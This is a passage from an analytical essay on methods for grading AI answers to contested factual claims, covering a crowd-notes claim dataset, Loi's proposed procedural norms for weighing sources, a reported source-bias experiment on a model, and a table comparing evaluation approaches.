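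The dataset uses notes written in 2025 that contributors still rated as helpful in late March 2026, so ratings on the newest notes had about three months to settle. The language model GPT-5.5 extracted claims that a reader could check without seeing the post. It labelled a claim false if the note refuted it and true if the note supported it. The dataset contains 15,992 claims about politics and finance in five languages, 9,970 true and 6,022 false.

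The research team judged some of the claims independently, and its verdicts matched the labels 90.3% of the time. Singh and colleagues found three main causes for the other 9.7%:

- The language model had changed the claim slightly, for instance by confusing "the highest" with "among the highest".
- The claim depended on a contested way of framing the facts, such as the legal status of Kashmir.
- The note dealt with the background to a claim and didn't directly support or refute it.

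If the team's verdicts are correct, a perfect model would score only about 90% on this test. The test could still expose weak models, but it couldn't rank very good ones.

The rating system also affects which claims get a label. If contributors on one side keep rejecting a note, it stays hidden and the claim never enters the dataset. This resembles deleting disputed claims, so the method probably works best where political opponents can already agree on the facts. The dataset also has no "inconclusive" label. Since it doesn't cover health, it gives no direct evidence about how such notes would work for claims about vaccines or masks.

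Notes also depend on the authorities they cite. The most common sources in the English notes include the US Justice Department, Congress, Reuters and Wikipedia. But contributors choose a source for each claim instead of following one list, so they can cite a court record for a conviction and a company's own website for its sales.

Singh and colleagues gave three models the links from the notes and also let them search the web. Grok-4.3's score rose by about 2 points and GPT-5-nano's by about 1.5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell slightly. Singh and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that the links help models check facts. That is plausible, but the labels came from notes based on the same links, so a model that relied on the links would tend to match the labels even when a note was wrong.

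### Rules for weighing sources

In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Michele Loi (2026) proposes regulating how an AI system reasons about sources while leaving its conclusions open. He contrasts two approaches. The "Platonic" approach assumes a privileged standard of correct reasoning and measures a system against it. By default, it judges an argument without regard to who makes it. The "Liberal" approach sets procedural rules that people who want to inquire together could not reasonably reject. It allows a system to consider the source if the system does so openly and applies the same logic to every side.

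A fixed tie-break doesn't fit neatly into either approach. Like the Platonic approach, it measures answers against an approved standard. But it relies entirely on the speaker's rank rather than ignoring who is speaking.

In Loi's view, the source should count only when the system can't check the claim itself. A mathematical proof is valid whoever wrote it, so the author's name adds nothing. Most claims are testimony, which the system can't check directly, so it should consider what the speaker knows, what they would be expected to say, and what consequences they would face for saying something else. Many cases are mixed. If an agency's report applies sound logic to figures that nobody outside the agency can inspect, the system should consider the source when judging the figures but not the logic.

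A statement can deserve extra credit when it goes against the speaker's interest. On this view, a government price index that contradicts the president is more believable than one that flatters him, provided that publishing it really hurt the source's interests in some way. Loi adds that the statement must be genuine, and that assumptions about what a source would normally say must be based on its documented positions, not stereotypes.

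Current models seem to follow no clear rule. In an experiment that Loi cites, GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of an argument about national security at 0.36 when it was labeled as coming from CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and at 0.64 when the same text was labeled as coming from College Republicans. For an argument about civil rights, the two labels made almost no difference (0.74 and 0.72). The model's written reasons suggest that it lowered the national security argument's score because CODEPINK seemed unlikely to have made it. Loi wants systems to judge separately whether an argument is good, whether its source is credible, and whether the source really made it.

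He sets out eight principles, including giving reasons, stating confidence accurately, saying where each claim came from and representing disagreements fairly. An evaluator could grade answers on these even when nobody knows the truth. A chatbot that explained why the evidence on glyphosate conflicts would score higher than one that only named an agency.

The principles are hard to turn into a score. Loi accepts that two systems could follow all of them and still reach different verdicts, and he leaves auditable standards to future work. Until those exist, the grader must decide whether a source really had something to lose by speaking or whether a disagreement was fairly presented, so the grader's own judgment becomes the authority. A system could also give careful reasons for a false conclusion, so when the truth is known, evaluations still need to score whether the answer is true, not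 just how the system reached it.

### Comparing the alternatives

The table compares these methods with the fixed ranking. Where no measurements exist, the entries are judgments based on how each method works.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Repeatability | Openness to manipulation | Speed of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | Same as the top source, where it covers the claim | Low | High | Resists repetition, but whoever controls the top source controls the key | As slow as the top source |
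| Audit-then-Score | 90.9% on known-answer claims; unknown on contested ones | High at first, then falling | Moderate, because auditors differ | One planted page may fool both challenger and auditor | Fast once a model raises a challenge |
| Learned weights | 87% on book authors with copy detection; can be worse than a vote without it | Low, if many sources cover the same questions | High with the same data and settings | Resists crude copying but not a few careful falsifiers | Waits until enough weight shifts to the new answer |
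| Attribution | Very high on what sources say; doesn't measure whether they are right | Low | High | A system can quote selectively | Immediate for what a source now says |
| Crowd notes | 90.3% agreement with the researchers' verdicts, on politics and finance | Low for the evaluator, since volunteers write the notes | High from one saved archive; ratings can change later | Needs support from people with different views | About three months in this dataset |
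| Procedural norms | Untested | High | Low | Depends on the grader | As fast as graders take in new evidence |

The accuracy figures aren't comparable. Huang and colleagues measured success mostly on errors they had planted, Dong and colleagues used book covers, and Singh and colleagues used their own team's verdicts. Nobody seems to have run all these methods on the same claims.

The differences between the methods are clearer if we imagine using each one in December 2025, just after the CDC rewrote its page, to score the claim that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism. A fixed ranking with the CDC at the top would probably have followed the change. Under Audit-then-Score, a challenger could have cited the new page, but a competent auditor would have rejected the challenge because the page contained no new study that outweighed the large Danish ones. Learned weights would have kept the label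 if most other health bodies held their position and few websites copied the CDC's new wording. Attribution would have recorded the disagreement without resolving it, and crowd notes might have produced no label if raters split along political lines. A grader who followed Loi's principles would have relied mainly on the published studies, which anyone can inspect, and given little weight to a page that matched what the health secretary had long believed.
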